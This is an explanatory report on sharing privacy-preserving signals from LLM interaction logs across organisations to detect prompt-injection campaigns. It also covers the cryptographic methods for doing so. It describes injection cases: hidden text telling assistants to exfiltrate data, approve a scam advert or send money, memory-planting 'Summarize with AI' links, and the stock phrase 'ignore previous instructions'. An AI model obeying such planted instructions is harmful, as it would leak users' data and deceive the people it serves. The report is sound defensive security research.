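# Federated logging of LLM API interactions for security monitoring: privacy, data minimisation and detection value

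## What LLM logs record and how they can be shared

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text in reply. Organisations build services on LLMs, such as a bank's help desk, a clinic's note-taking assistant or a software firm's coding agent. Each service is a deployment, with its own users and logs. A deployment usually sends requests through an interface called an API to the provider, the company that runs the model. Security teams log this traffic so that they can work out who attacked a service, when and how.

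A team can normally search only its own logs. Law, contracts and company policy stop it from sharing its users' prompts with others, so an attack that reaches many deployments appears in each as a single odd event. Federated logging is meant to address this by keeping logs with the organisations that made them and sharing only signals derived from them. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the logs contain, how much the signals reveal and how many more attacks they help people catch.

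### The log record

A log record is the stored trace of one interaction between a deployment and a model. The open-source project OpenTelemetry, which publishes common formats for monitoring data, has a draft format for such records. These are its main fields, with example values from OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*:

| Field | Example | Recorded by default? |
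|---|---|---|
| Operation and provider | chat; openai | Yes |
| Model requested, model that answered | gpt-4; gpt-4-0613 | Yes |
| Conversation ID | A code that links the turns of one chat | Yes, when available |
| Tokens (word fragments) in and out | 100; 180 | Yes |
| Tool name | get_weather | Yes |
| System instructions from the developer | "You are a language translator." | Only if switched on |
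| Input messages | "Weather in Paris?" | Only if switched on |
| Output messages | "The weather in Paris is currently rainy…" | Only if switched on |
| Tool arguments and result | Paris; "rainy, 57°F" | Only if switched on |

By default, OpenTelemetry's format leaves out everything a person wrote. OpenTelemetry's reasons are storage cost, regulation and the need for separate access rules. For production systems with sensitive data, it recommends keeping the content in a separate store and putting only a reference in the record. The project still labels the format as in development and, according to OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, has moved it to its own repository.

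By default, the logs contain little information for detecting attacks. They show that a tool ran but not what the model instructed it to do. For documents that a service looks up, the log should include at least an ID and a relevance score, so a document that carries an attack may appear only as "doc_123, 0.95". If a team turns on content logging, the log can instead contain too much. The input field includes the whole chat history sent to the model, so the record of a tenth turn can repeat the previous nine.

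Logs of agents, which are models that use tools in a loop, need further fields because an investigator will want to know who authorised an action. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists the instruction behind each call, the permissions in force, the chain of agents that passed the task along and the policy decision, with sensitive tool inputs redacted. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) goes further towards data minimisation, the principle of processing no more personal data than the purpose needs, and proposes storing hashes of tool inputs and outputs instead of the text. A hash is a short code computed from the text, and any change to the text produces a completely different code. Two organisations can therefore compare hashes to confirm that they received the identical file, but not to detect a reworded version.

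### Who along the way can keep a record

The application's developers can record the most, since their code handles the user's account, fetches documents and runs tools. Many companies also send their model traffic through a gateway, a layer between their applications and the model providers. Soto, in *Splunking the LLM Gateways. Search Head Meets Prompt Head*, calls the gateway a chokepoint because every request passes through it. Gateway logs can record each request's user, application, cost and processing region. They may also hold the prompt or only its hash, and the results from guardrails, the filters that block unwanted content.

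Providers can also log interactions. The software company Elastic built detection rules on the invocation logs of AWS Bedrock, Amazon's model-hosting service. These logs contain prompts, responses and guardrail results. A provider has an advantage over its customers because it already holds the traffic of many deployments, but it cannot see deployments that use a competitor.

A reseller or an aggregator, a company that offers many providers' models through one API, may sit between the application and the provider. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how this intermediary ends the client's encrypted connection and opens a new one to the provider. Its system therefore holds the full exchange in plain text while the request lasts, including tool outputs and any passwords in the traffic. A request can pass through several such intermediaries. *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件*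 (2026), a news digest by the anoni.net community, reports on reseller marketplaces where the lowest bidder takes a request and can read and keep customers' prompts by turning on request logs.

Some providers offer zero data retention (ZDR). According to the digest's English edition, *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), this means that the provider does not routinely store prompts and responses once it has processed a request. ZDR is a promise that binds only the company that makes it. Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, planted traceable fake credentials in two million prompts and found that some providers had ignored ZDR settings. If a provider does honour ZDR, it has no old prompts to search when a new attack comes to light, so anyone who wants a security signal from that traffic has to compute it as the request passes through.

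### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It works because a model receives instructions and the content it is processing as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, gives a harmless example. An employee tired of recruitment spam added a line to a LinkedIn bio telling AI recruiting tools to include a flan recipe in their messages, and one of them did. This was an indirect injection because the instruction was in content the tool was reading. Typing the same line into the tool's chat box would have been a direct injection.

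Indirect injection is more relevant to federated logging than direct injection because a single text can reach many AI systems. CrowdStrike notes that an attacker could, for example, hide an instruction in an industry research report, but gives no count of such cases. An injection campaign occurs when one actor aims the same injection, or variants of it, at several deployments, or when other actors copy it.

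*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) proposes checking a deployment's user input, retrieved documents and tool outputs for such text. It also proposes checking where outside content lands in the final prompt, because text at the very end is the most likely to take over the model's behaviour.

### One document, forty deployments

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, forty organisations each run one LLM deployment. Over eight days, six of them (a software firm, a bank, an insurer, a clinic, a university and a haulage company) receive a PDF supplier questionnaire. White text on a white background instructs any AI assistant to send its summary of the file to an outside web address. The attacker has varied the wording slightly in each copy.

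The software firm receives its copy of the questionnaire on day 1. It logs full content, but its detector does not flag the wording and nobody reviews the log. On day 2 the bank's detector flags its copy and an analyst confirms the injection. She cannot tell whether the bank is the only target. On day 4 the questionnaire reaches the clinic, which has content logging switched off because it handles patient data. Its log shows only that the assistant fetched a document and called a web tool, as it does hundreds of times a day. The other three organisations log content but notice nothing.

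Comparing the six records shows that the same instruction, with the same web address, went to six organisations with no common line of business, which is evidence against an attack aimed at banks. The software firm received it first. The bank's confirmed case also explains the other five records, which nobody had thought worth opening.

Such a pattern is unlikely to arise by chance, at least on simple assumptions. Suppose the bank circulates a code for its injection, and each of the other 39 deployments independently has a 1% chance of a false match. The probability of four or more false matches would then be about 6 in 10,000. However, the assumption of independence is weak. If the supplier also sends out a genuine questionnaire without the hidden line, every deployment that holds a copy may produce a false match for the same reason.

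*BinaryShield* (Gill, Isak and Dressman, 2025), a Microsoft design for sharing such codes, describes the same problem within a single company and calls it a "correlation gap". A company's consumer chat service and its enterprise assistant may be separated by a compliance boundary, a legal or organisational line that user data may not cross. The team that finds an attack on one service then cannot show the prompt to the team that runs the other.

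### What can leave a deployment

The bank has a range of things it could send to the other 39, listed here roughly from most to least revealing.

| Signal | What the bank would send | What an analyst elsewhere can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Raw prompt | The employee's question, the questionnaire and the hidden line | Read it, reproduce the attack, write an exact rule |
| Redacted prompt | The same text with placeholders for names and account numbers | Nearly as much |
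| Embedding | A list of, say, 768 numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together | Search old and new traffic for reworded copies |
| Fingerprint | 768 bits computed from the embedding | Run the same search, less accurately |
| Model update | Adjustments to a shared detector after training on the bank's logs | Run a better detector, without learning which attack improved it |
| Count | "Five deployments have matched this item" | Judge how far an attack has spread and whether it is growing |
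| Bare alert | "Injection confirmed, day 2" | Pay closer attention, with nothing to search for |

After redaction, an analyst can still see the purpose of a text. In an example from Gill and colleagues, a request to transfer $5000 from John Smith's account becomes "Transfer [AMOUNT] from [PERSON]'s account [ACCOUNT]". The remaining words may still identify someone, even without a name, as in "the only pharmacist in the village".

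Gill and colleagues refuse to share embeddings, citing research in which attackers rebuilt the original text from these numbers. Their fingerprint is made from the embedding of a redacted prompt and keeps only the sign of each number, 1 for positive and 0 otherwise, which cuts 32 bits per number to one. The software then flips some bits at random, a step that draws on differential privacy, a mathematical limit on what a release can reveal about any one input. A program compares two fingerprints by counting the positions at which they differ. Two unrelated random codes of 768 bits differ at about 384 positions, whereas fingerprints of a prompt and a reworded copy should differ at noticeably fewer. The bank would broadcast its fingerprint, and the others would search their own logs with it and return only the number of matches.

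In federated learning, participants train one shared model by exchanging model updates while their data stays where it is. This works better for gradually improving everyone's detector than for sending an urgent warning about one questionnaire.

The order in the table is not strict. A count of one can expose more than a noisy fingerprint if only one clinic takes part and the item concerns a rare disease. Threshold reporting deals with this by revealing an item only after a set number of participants have reported it. Metadata also leaks information. Gill and colleagues attach the region and the tools in use to each fingerprint and treat both as non-private, but among 40 participants, "northern region, prescription tool" might well identify a single clinic.

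### Sensitive text and wrong flags

Much of a traditional security log consists of fixed fields, such as a network address, a port and a byte count, whereas a prompt is free text that can contain whatever a user needs help with. Users paste in emails and contracts, so the record holds data about people who never used the service. Developers paste in code that still contains passwords and access keys. Questions can reveal an illness to a clinic's assistant, or a dispute to a law firm's assistant before the other side knows of it. Even collections of attack prompts contain personal details. When Gill and colleagues ran a redaction tool over one, it most often found people's names, though attack prompts often involve role-play, so some of those names may well be invented.

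The main privacy risk in any sharing scheme comes from false flags, which are ordinary prompts that a detector mistakes for attacks. The users who wrote them have a much stronger claim to secrecy than attackers do, and will usually be far more numerous. Suppose a deployment receives 100,000 prompts a day, ten of which contain an injection. A detector that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest produces 9 true flags and about 500 false ones. If the deployment shares flagged prompts automatically, in any form, about 98% of what it shares comes from users who did nothing wrong.

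Ordinary language can easily cause such mistakes. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* lists imperative verbs as one suspicious pattern. A nurse who writes "ignore the earlier instructions from Dr Weber and halve the dose" would trigger a rule based on that pattern, and the flagged prompt would include details of a patient's treatment. Gill and colleagues cite wrongly flagged users as a reason to redact before any other step. A human check before sharing would remove many false flags, but a colleague would then read the nurse's prompt and the warning would go out later. Correct flags can also expose private text, because an indirect injection puts the hostile line in the same prompt as an innocent user's question and files.

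### Detection value

Detection value, the benefit to weigh against these drawbacks, is what sharing adds to a deployment's own monitoring. It is measured by extra recall, time saved and false alarms.

Recall is the share of attacks that somebody catches. In the example of the 40 deployments, it is one in six without sharing. If the bank's fingerprint matches the copies at the software firm, the insurer, the university and the haulage company, recall rises by four in six, to five in six. The clinic still misses its copy because it kept no text to compare.

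The time saved differs between participants. Suppose the software firm would have found the injection in a routine review on day 30. A warning on day 2 saves it 28 days, but comes too late to stop the first summary from leaving. The insurer, the university and the haulage company receive the questionnaire after the warning and can block it.

False alarms are a drawback of the scheme because they waste analysts' time and expose users' prompts. If three of the 34 untouched deployments hold the supplier's genuine questionnaire and match on it, an analyst at each has to open a user's prompt to find out that the alarm was false.

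Published results cover these measures unevenly. Gill and colleagues report recall and false positives for matching pairs of prompts, using a test set with equal numbers of attack and benign pairs. These results show how well fingerprints recognise a reworded attack, but they don't measure extra recall, which also depends on how many of those attacks the receiving service would have caught by itself. Gill and colleagues also write that an attack found in one service may have gone undetected in another for months, but they present this delay as a possibility, not a measurement.

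## Field evidence on whether the same injections reach many deployments

The bank's fingerprint helps the other 39 deployments only if some of them receive the same injection. Ideally, studies would measure how often that happens by comparing the injections that many deployments receive. Most field studies from 2025 and 2026 instead count the websites that publish injections, the companies that send them out or the network addresses that probe decoy servers. These studies show that people often copy injections, but that most of the widely copied ones are pranks or attempts to keep bots away. There is much less evidence of a single harmful injection reaching many deployments.

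### Hidden instructions on the public web

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) made the most detailed of these counts in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, covering 1.2 billion pages on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They looked for 3,963 known phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", then sorted the matches, largely by hand, to remove tutorials and articles that only discuss injections. That left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000. Searches of Censys and Shodan, two services that scan machines connected to the internet, brought the total to 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts.

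Khodayari and colleagues measured copying by replacing variable parts, such as numbers, with placeholders and grouping texts that shared most of their words. The injections fell into 363 templates. The 54 most common templates made up 95% of all injections, and 144 templates appeared only once.

The 95% figure makes copying look more widespread than it is. A site owner who adds one hidden line to a page design may publish it on a thousand pages, so the number of hosts is a better guide to how far a text has travelled. These are the figures for six of the commonest templates:

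| What the template tells an AI system to do | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Return a given quantity of random numbers | 3,504 | 373 |
| Tell a story about a given topic | 1,463 | 2 |
| Send the user to a given website, then stop | 1,262 | 1 |
| Stop with an error | 1,181 | 5 |
| Repeat a fixed string indefinitely | 1,023 | 1,018 |
| Write an editorial about a given topic | 998 | 12 |

Only two of the six templates appeared on many hosts, and one of those may have a single origin. The counts for the "repeat indefinitely" template almost exactly match those for X-LLM, a non-standard header field (headers are technical information that a server sends ahead of a page). X-LLM carried 1,022 injections on 1,017 hosts. One owner with many servers, or one piece of server software, could account for nearly all of these injections.

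The search method also favours copied text. Searching for known phrases finds injections that resemble earlier ones but misses new wordings, other languages and disguised text. Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound for this reason. One-off texts therefore probably make up a larger share of all injections than of those they collected.

Most of the copied text is more of a nuisance than a danger. More than half of the injections, 8,469, were meant to fill the AI system's output with nonsense. Thousands more were meant to stop AI systems from reusing a site's content, or to make bots reveal themselves. Only 13 injections, on 10 hosts, were meant to extract data such as passwords or a developer's hidden instructions, and another 157, on 24 hosts, contained destructive commands, such as deleting a database. A scheme that shared every match would therefore mostly share pranks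 and anti-scraping notices.

Web scans count attempts, and few attempts seem to succeed. Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarise the pages that contained 100 of the prompts, in four page formats. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 8%, for small models that received the page as plain text, which removes the signs that a line was hidden. An agent with tools and a longer task might follow injections more or less often. If rates are this low in practice, most deployments that read a copied injection have no incident that would lead anyone to check the log.

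Injections on websites also tend to stay up for months. Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of the affected pages in the Internet Archive. An injection was already present in 66% of the copies from a year earlier and in 93% of those from three months earlier. A shared warning about such a page could therefore protect later visitors even if it arrived weeks late. The same delay would make a warning useless against the supplier questionnaire, which reached six organisations in eight days.

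Google published its own scan of Common Crawl in April 2026. It also began by searching for known phrases, then used Gemini to judge the intent of each match and had people review the results. Most matches were educational material. Detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no absolute numbers, so the increase could be a few cases or thousands. Google attributes most of the malicious cases to individual site owners running experiments or pranks. However, one promotional prompt looked like it came from an automated search engine optimisation tool, which could put the same wording on every customer's site.

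Common Crawl leaves out pages that require a login and most social media. It also contains no email or private documents, so a web scan would not have found the bank's questionnaire.

### Cases published by security companies

In March 2026 Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, described 12 cases from its monitoring of web traffic. Some were more serious than the typical injection in Common Crawl. One page advertised military-style glasses with a fake discount and fake comments, and contained hidden instructions for AI systems that review advertisements to approve it. Palo Alto Networks knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked. Across its data, the most common aim was to produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%). Without a total, these percentages do not show how many sites or victims were involved.

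Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten live injections that the security company Forcepoint found in April 2026 by searching for four trigger phrases. Sewani writes that shared templates across several domains point to organised tooling, but does not count the templates or the domains. One of the ten pages tells the AI system to send users to the site's own address and ends with "Stop here". Sewani calls this technique one of the most widely deployed. Khodayari and colleagues found a template with the same request and closing words 1,262 times, all on one host. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor Forcepoint found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

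Palo Alto Networks published 16 addresses and Sewani ten, and only one site is on both lists. Its hidden text is an instruction for AI agents to send $5,000 to a PayPal account. Palo Alto Networks found the same text on a second site, whose name matches the name of the PayPal account, so one person appears to run both sites. Each list also includes a different site whose page metadata directs AI agents to a Stripe donation link, so those two sites may share a template or an owner.

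Both companies sell protection against these attacks, and each chose which cases to publish. They have a reason to favour striking examples over repetitive ones, such as requests for random numbers, because striking examples make better articles. Their lists are good evidence that a certain kind of attack exists, but they don't reliably show how common it is.

### Links that plant a recommendation

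Microsoft (2026) studied injections closer to where they are received, using links in email traffic. Many AI assistants accept links that fill in a prompt for the user. Some companies put such links behind "Summarize with AI" buttons and add a sentence to the prompt asking the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. An assistant with a memory feature may then favour that company in later conversations.

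Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies, all real businesses, in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. The wording was similar across companies because many had used the same sort of tool. Microsoft traced the practice to freely available software, including the CiteMET package, which provides ready-made code for the buttons.

This is the clearest example of many senders adapting one attack. Each prompt names a different company and page, so comparing hashes would miss the resemblance, but a simple rule can find the prompts. Microsoft recommends searching for links to AI assistants that carry prompts containing words such as "remember", "trusted" or "citation". An organisation can share such a rule without revealing anything about its users.

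Microsoft does not report how many organisations received the links, how many people clicked on them or how often an assistant stored the instruction. The 31 companies are the senders, so that count does not show how many organisations their messages reached.

### Decoy servers

A honeypot is a decoy server that has no real users and records whatever strangers send it. In *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) ran four honeypots from 29 June to 20 September 2026, two with a cloud company and two on a university network. The decoys imitated Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own machines. They received 290,887 requests from 2,793 network addresses. About 65% of the addresses contacted only one decoy, and 8% contacted all four.

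The low overlap in addresses does not prove that the attackers were different people because, as Elzer and colleagues point out, one attacker may use many addresses. The prompts repeat far more than the addresses do. The main text-generation endpoint received about 53,000 requests but only 4,378 distinct prompts. Of these, 2,674 were simple sums and 1,531 asked the model to reverse a string of random letters. The remaining 173 prompts accounted for about 19,800 requests.

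Hash matching would detect repeats of the 173 prompts but almost none of the reversal requests, because 1,536 requests contained 1,531 different strings. Elzer and colleagues do not report how many prompts appeared at more than one decoy.

Few of the prompts were injections. Most seem to have been checks on whether the server worked and which model it ran. The exceptions included an attempt to create a model with a built-in instruction to ignore all earlier instructions and send user data to an outside address. This attempt was part of a single campaign that also included attempts to read internal files and services.

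Other honeypots recorded a few very active attackers. GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, captured 91,403 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026. *First Publicly Confirmed Threat Actor Targeting AI Systems* reports that two network addresses produced 80,469 of them in eleven days. The attackers were testing more than 70 model endpoints to find misconfigured servers that would give them free access to commercial models. Defused, another honeypot operator, noticed similar activity at about the same time. In a separate campaign, attackers tried to make servers connect to machines they controlled. According to SecurityWeek's *LLMs in Attacker Crosshairs, Warns Threat Intel Firm*, most attacks in that campaign had the same signature, which suggests automated tools.

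*InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) reports the opposite pattern, in which one attack came from several addresses. Three sources sent its decoy the same program for stealing cloud passwords. A shared list of bad addresses would have needed three entries to cover the attack, but one fingerprint of the program would have been enough.

Sharing could have helped in both cases, but neither attack was a prompt injection. Honeypots attract people who scan the internet for open servers, but they have no users to open a supplier's PDF, so they would miss an injection hidden in one.

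Threat reports by model providers also tend to describe misuse other than injection. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a group that used Anthropic's coding agent to attack about thirty organisations. Anthropic could connect these attacks because they all ran through its service. However, the organisations were hacking targets, and the report does not show one injection reaching thirty deployments.

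### How readily attackers change their wording

Attackers can reword a prompt with almost no effort. The best evidence of how much they do so comes from a contest. In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) invited people to send injections that would make a simulated email assistant, protected by various defences, call a tool without permission. The 839 participants submitted 208,095 distinct attacks, an average of almost 250 each.

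The contest probably exaggerates how much ordinary attackers vary their text, because participants were trying to beat the defences and could keep trying. Somebody who emails a questionnaire to a bank may never learn whether the assistant read it, let alone which sentence revealed the attack. Two texts also count as distinct even if they differ by a single word, so the 208,095 attacks may contain far fewer ideas. Matching by meaning could group many of them, and experiments on fingerprints test how well this works.

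Some attackers vary their text before anybody has blocked it. The page with the military-style glasses contained 24 attempts to deliver its instruction. Some copies used invisible characters or look-alike letters from other alphabets. Others were in French, Chinese, Russian or Hebrew, or in an encoding that a program has to decode. If a deployment logs the page as it arrived, fingerprints of these copies may have little in common even though all of them are meant to get the same approval.

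Few attackers seem to disguise their injections so far. Palo Alto Networks found a single injected prompt on 75.8% of the affected pages, most commonly delivered as plain visible text. Attackers have little reason to disguise an instruction while many AI systems have no filter to stop it. If shared detection became common, they would have more reason to disguise their instructions, and the reuse rates measured in 2025 and 2026 would then overstate the benefit of sharing.

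### Older evidence from network security

*Collaborating Against Common Enemies* (Katti, Krishnamurthy and Katabi, 2005) studied shared attackers in conventional network security by comparing logs from 1,700 intrusion detection systems, which raise alerts about suspicious network traffic. About 20% of the attacking addresses targeted more than one network, and those addresses caused over 40% of all alerts. They typically reached the different networks within a few minutes, so exchanging lists of addresses only occasionally would have been too slow. The overlap was concentrated in stable groups of four to six systems, and sharing within such a group brought almost the same benefit as sharing with all 1,700.

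In collaborative predictive blacklisting, organisations use each other's logs to predict which addresses will attack them next. *Controlled Data Sharing for Collaborative Predictive Blacklisting* (Freudiger, De Cristofaro and Brito, 2015) tested this method on two months of data from DShield, a service that pools firewall logs from volunteers. Sharing improved prediction accuracy by up to 105% on average, depending on the sharing strategy.

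Li, Dunn and colleagues (2019) are more sceptical in *Reading the Tea Leaves*. They compared threat feeds, the lists of malicious addresses and files that security teams subscribe to, and found little overlap between them. Low overlap can mean that each feed covers attacks the others miss, so combining them adds a lot. It can also mean that an item on one list seldom turns up anywhere else and is of little use to other subscribers. Either explanation could also apply to the Palo Alto Networks and Forcepoint lists, which have only one site in common.

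Two of these findings would be useful in designing a federated scheme for LLM logs if they also hold for injections. If injections cluster in small groups, six well-chosen partners might be almost as useful as forty, and participants would have to trust far fewer parties. If injections arrive within minutes of each other, a daily exchange would be too slow. The findings may not carry over, because much of the traffic in the older logs came from automated scanners, which can try thousands of networks in an hour, whereas a hidden line on a website takes effect whenever someone's assistant happens to visit.

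The largest difference is in what the organisations compare. A network address is the same string in every log, and an attacker needs time or money to get a new one, but a sentence can be reworded in countless ways. The log of an indirect injection may not contain the attacker's address, because the text arrived through a search result or a colleague's attachment.

Some parts of an injection behave like the older identifiers. An attacker needs a payment account to receive money, or somewhere to receive data. The web address in the supplier questionnaire, for example, was the same in every copy. Deployments could compare such addresses exactly while revealing little about their users, unless an address also contains data from the conversation.

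### Copies, variants and one-off attacks

How much a shared view could add depends on how an attack spreads.

Mass-copied injections are the easiest to match. However, the copies that researchers have counted are mostly on public websites, where a scanner can find them without access to anyone's logs. Many also contain stock phrases such as "ignore all previous instructions", which a deployment's own filter should catch. Federated logging would therefore probably add little recall for these injections. Its main use would be to show which of the known texts real assistants are reading, which a web scan cannot measure.

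Federated logging has more scope to help with adapted variants than with exact copies. Microsoft's 50 prompts and the reworded questionnaire are hard to find by searching for exact copies, and they travel through email and documents that no web scan covers. As with the questionnaire, one deployment's confirmed case can help others find versions they missed, provided that the matching method tolerates changes in wording. This is the strongest case for federated logging, but also the least well measured. Microsoft counted senders and the contest took place in a single simulated system, so neither shows how often variants of one harmful injection reach separate organisations.

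Sharing cannot prevent or reveal a one-off attack, because no other deployment receives the same text to match. CrowdStrike cites a job applicant who hid more than 120 lines of code in the file data of a headshot photo to influence an AI hiring platform. It also warns that attackers can place an injection on web pages that one company's employees are likely to visit. An investigator might learn from sharing that nobody else has reported a match, but this is weak evidence of a targeted attack, since deployments like the clinic would report no match whether or not the attack was targeted.

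An attack can move from one group to another. The request for a flan recipe began as one employee's joke on LinkedIn, but by March 2026 Palo Alto Networks was using flan recipes as its example of a type of injection. Even a perfect matching system would have missed the original, though it could have helped detect imitations.

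## What cryptography and differential privacy can guarantee

Federated logging is most useful for detecting reworded copies of one harmful injection, but this requires comparing texts that their owners will not show each other. Several cryptographic methods can compare or count data while keeping the inputs hidden, but the result can still reveal information about them. If 40 organisations add up their private counts, anyone who knows the total and 39 of the counts can work out the last one. Differential privacy addresses this by limiting how much the result can depend on any one participant.

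The supplier questionnaire, with its reworded hidden line and unchanging web address, is a useful test for these methods.

| Technique | What comes out | Does it match reworded text? |
|---|---|---|
| Private set intersection | Items that two organisations have in common | No, though a slower "fuzzy" version can |
| Secure aggregation | A total over many organisations | Only if each organisation does its own matching first |
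| Threshold reporting | Items that a set number of organisations reported | No |
| Attested hardware | Whatever an approved program computes | Yes, if the program can |

### Private set intersection

Private set intersection lets two organisations find the items they both hold without showing each other the rest. *Towards Scalable Fuzzy PSI via Efficient Fuzzy Matching* (2026) lists two established uses: finding which of a user's contacts are on a service and checking passwords against known breaches.

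Many versions rely on an oblivious pseudorandom function, which lets one party apply a secret key to another party's item without seeing the item. Suppose the insurer wants to know whether its logs contain any of the hostile web addresses on the bank's list.

1. The bank uses a secret key to turn each address on its list into a code, and sends the codes to the insurer.
2. The insurer disguises its own addresses and sends them to the bank, which applies the key and returns the results.
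3. The insurer removes the disguise, which leaves it with a code for each of its addresses. It then looks for those codes on the bank's list.

The insurer learns which addresses are on both lists and how long the bank's list is. The bank learns only how many addresses the insurer checked.

Plain hashes would protect the bank's list less well, because the insurer could hash every address it could think of and compare the results privately. *xDup* (Rausch, Chatel and Lueks, 2026) raises this objection to the hashed lists that some aid organisations exchange. With a secret key, each guess requires an exchange with the bank. A determined participant can still discover entries by guessing repeatedly, and Rausch and colleagues see query limits as the only control.

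Researchers have already applied the technique to platforms that security teams use to share information about attacks. Mousa, Lameski and colleagues added it to OpenCTI (*Anonymous CTI Sharing*), and Preuveneers and Joosen tested it in MISP (*Privacy-Preserving Correlation of Cross-Organizational Cyber Threat Intelligence with Private Graph Intersections*). Preuveneers and Joosen also tried a version in which a third party computes the overlap. This version needs less computing, but each organisation has to trust the third party not to collude with the other.

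A two-party protocol is awkward for a large group because comparing every pair among 40 organisations would take 780 runs. The standard protocol also detects only exact matches, so it would find the questionnaire's web address but miss the reworded line.

Fuzzy private set intersection finds pairs of items within a chosen distance of each other. According to *Fuzzy PSI from Symmetric Primitives with Exact Logarithmic Dependence on Distance Threshold* (2026), this research is at a fairly early stage and the protocols are still too inefficient to deploy easily. xDup, one of the more practical examples, helps aid organisations find people who have registered twice. It turns names and birth dates into strings of bits and counts the positions at which they differ. On synthetic data it missed 0.6% of duplicates.

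xDup takes three hours at its target size, which is about 2,000 new registrations checked against 100,000 records, or 200 million comparisons. If the running time grows in proportion to the number of comparisons, checking one confirmed injection against a log of 100,000 prompts would take a few seconds, but comparing two such logs in full would take about 150 hours. Fuzzy matching therefore looks better suited to following up a known attack than to searching all traffic for unknown ones.

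Rausch and colleagues also assume that differences between records are accidental, such as typing errors. An attacker rewords a prompt on purpose and can change it as much as its meaning allows. Raising the permitted distance between matching records would catch more of these versions, but according to *Towards Scalable Fuzzy PSI via Efficient Fuzzy Matching*, large distances can severely slow some designs.

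### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation produces a total without revealing the individual numbers. Suppose the bank has circulated a fingerprint of its injection and wants to know how many other organisations found a match, without learning which ones. Each organisation searches its own log and answers 1 for a match or 0 for no match.

*Prio* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, 2017) describes a simple way to add up such answers. Each organisation splits its answer into two shares, picking one at random and choosing the other so that the two add up to the answer. It then sends the shares to different servers. The arithmetic wraps round at a fixed number, here 97, so 98 counts as 1.

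| Organisation | Answer | Share for server A | Share for server B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | 1 | 23 | 75 |
| University | 1 | 58 | 40 |
| Clinic | 0 | 12 | 85 |
| Total | 2 | 93 | 6 |

Each share is a random number that reveals nothing by itself. The servers publish only their totals, 93 and 6, which add up to 99, or 2 modulo 97. The answers stay private if at least one server's operator is honest, but the total is reliable only if every operator is honest.

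In this simple version, a malicious participant could send shares of 50 instead of 1 and ruin the total. The full Prio system requires each participant to prove that their answer lies in the permitted range, and the servers can check the proof without seeing the answer. The proof does not show that the answer is true, so a participant could still send a false 1.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is working on a standard for this kind of system. The October 2026 draft, *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* by Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, uses two servers, a leader and a helper. Participants send both shares to the leader, with the helper's share encrypted so that the leader cannot read it. A separate party, the collector, receives the total.

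Forty organisations may be too few for this protocol to protect well. Geoghegan and colleagues write that reasonable privacy requires many participants, though they leave the minimum to each operator. They also describe two attacks that matter more in a small group. A collector could submit made-up reports and subtract them from the total, leaving only a few real ones. A dishonest leader could assemble a batch from a single participant's reports. Checking participants' identities helps against both attacks, and should be easier for 40 organisations that have signed a contract than for millions of anonymous phones.

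### Threshold reporting

Counting matches works only after someone has announced what to look for, but threshold reporting can reveal an unannounced item if enough organisations report it. *STAR* (Davidson, Genereux and colleagues, 2021) describes a design from Brave, a browser company. With a threshold of five, it would handle the questionnaire's web address as follows.

1. Each organisation sends the address in disguise to a randomness server, which applies a secret key. Organisations with the same address end up with the same random-looking value, but the server's operator does not see the address.
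2. The organisation divides this value into three parts. One part yields an encryption key, another determines how to split the key into shares that fit together, and the last serves as a tag. The organisation encrypts the address and sends the encrypted text, one share and the tag to an aggregation server.
3. The aggregation server groups the reports by tag. Five matching shares are enough to rebuild the key and decrypt the reports, but four are not.

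The operator of the aggregation server learns every address that reaches the threshold. For addresses below the threshold, it still sees how many reports match and, unless a proxy hides the senders, which organisations sent them. If the operator can guess an address, it can request the matching tag from the randomness server and see who reported that address. To limit this, the randomness server changes its key before the reports are submitted, so the operator must make any guesses before the key changes. The method takes little computing time, as Davidson and colleagues processed a million reports in about 20 seconds.

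STAR needs exact matches. If the hidden line appeared in six different wordings, each would produce its own tag with only one report, and STAR would reveal none of them. Reports of the shared web address would match.

*Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (Cook, Patton and Schoppmann, 2026) specifies Poplar1, another way to find frequent strings. Davidson and colleagues criticise methods of this type because they also reveal common beginnings. In their example, the threshold is four and twelve people name a country that begins with "United". Five answer "United States of America" and four "United Kingdom", so the servers' operators can work out that the other three answered "United Arab Emirates".

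### Attested hardware

The organisations could instead send their encrypted prompts to a machine with a trusted execution environment, which is hardware that shields a running program and its data from the machine's operator. The hardware can also prove to outsiders which program is running, through a proof called attestation. This approach stretches the idea of federated logging, since the prompts leave the organisations that own them.

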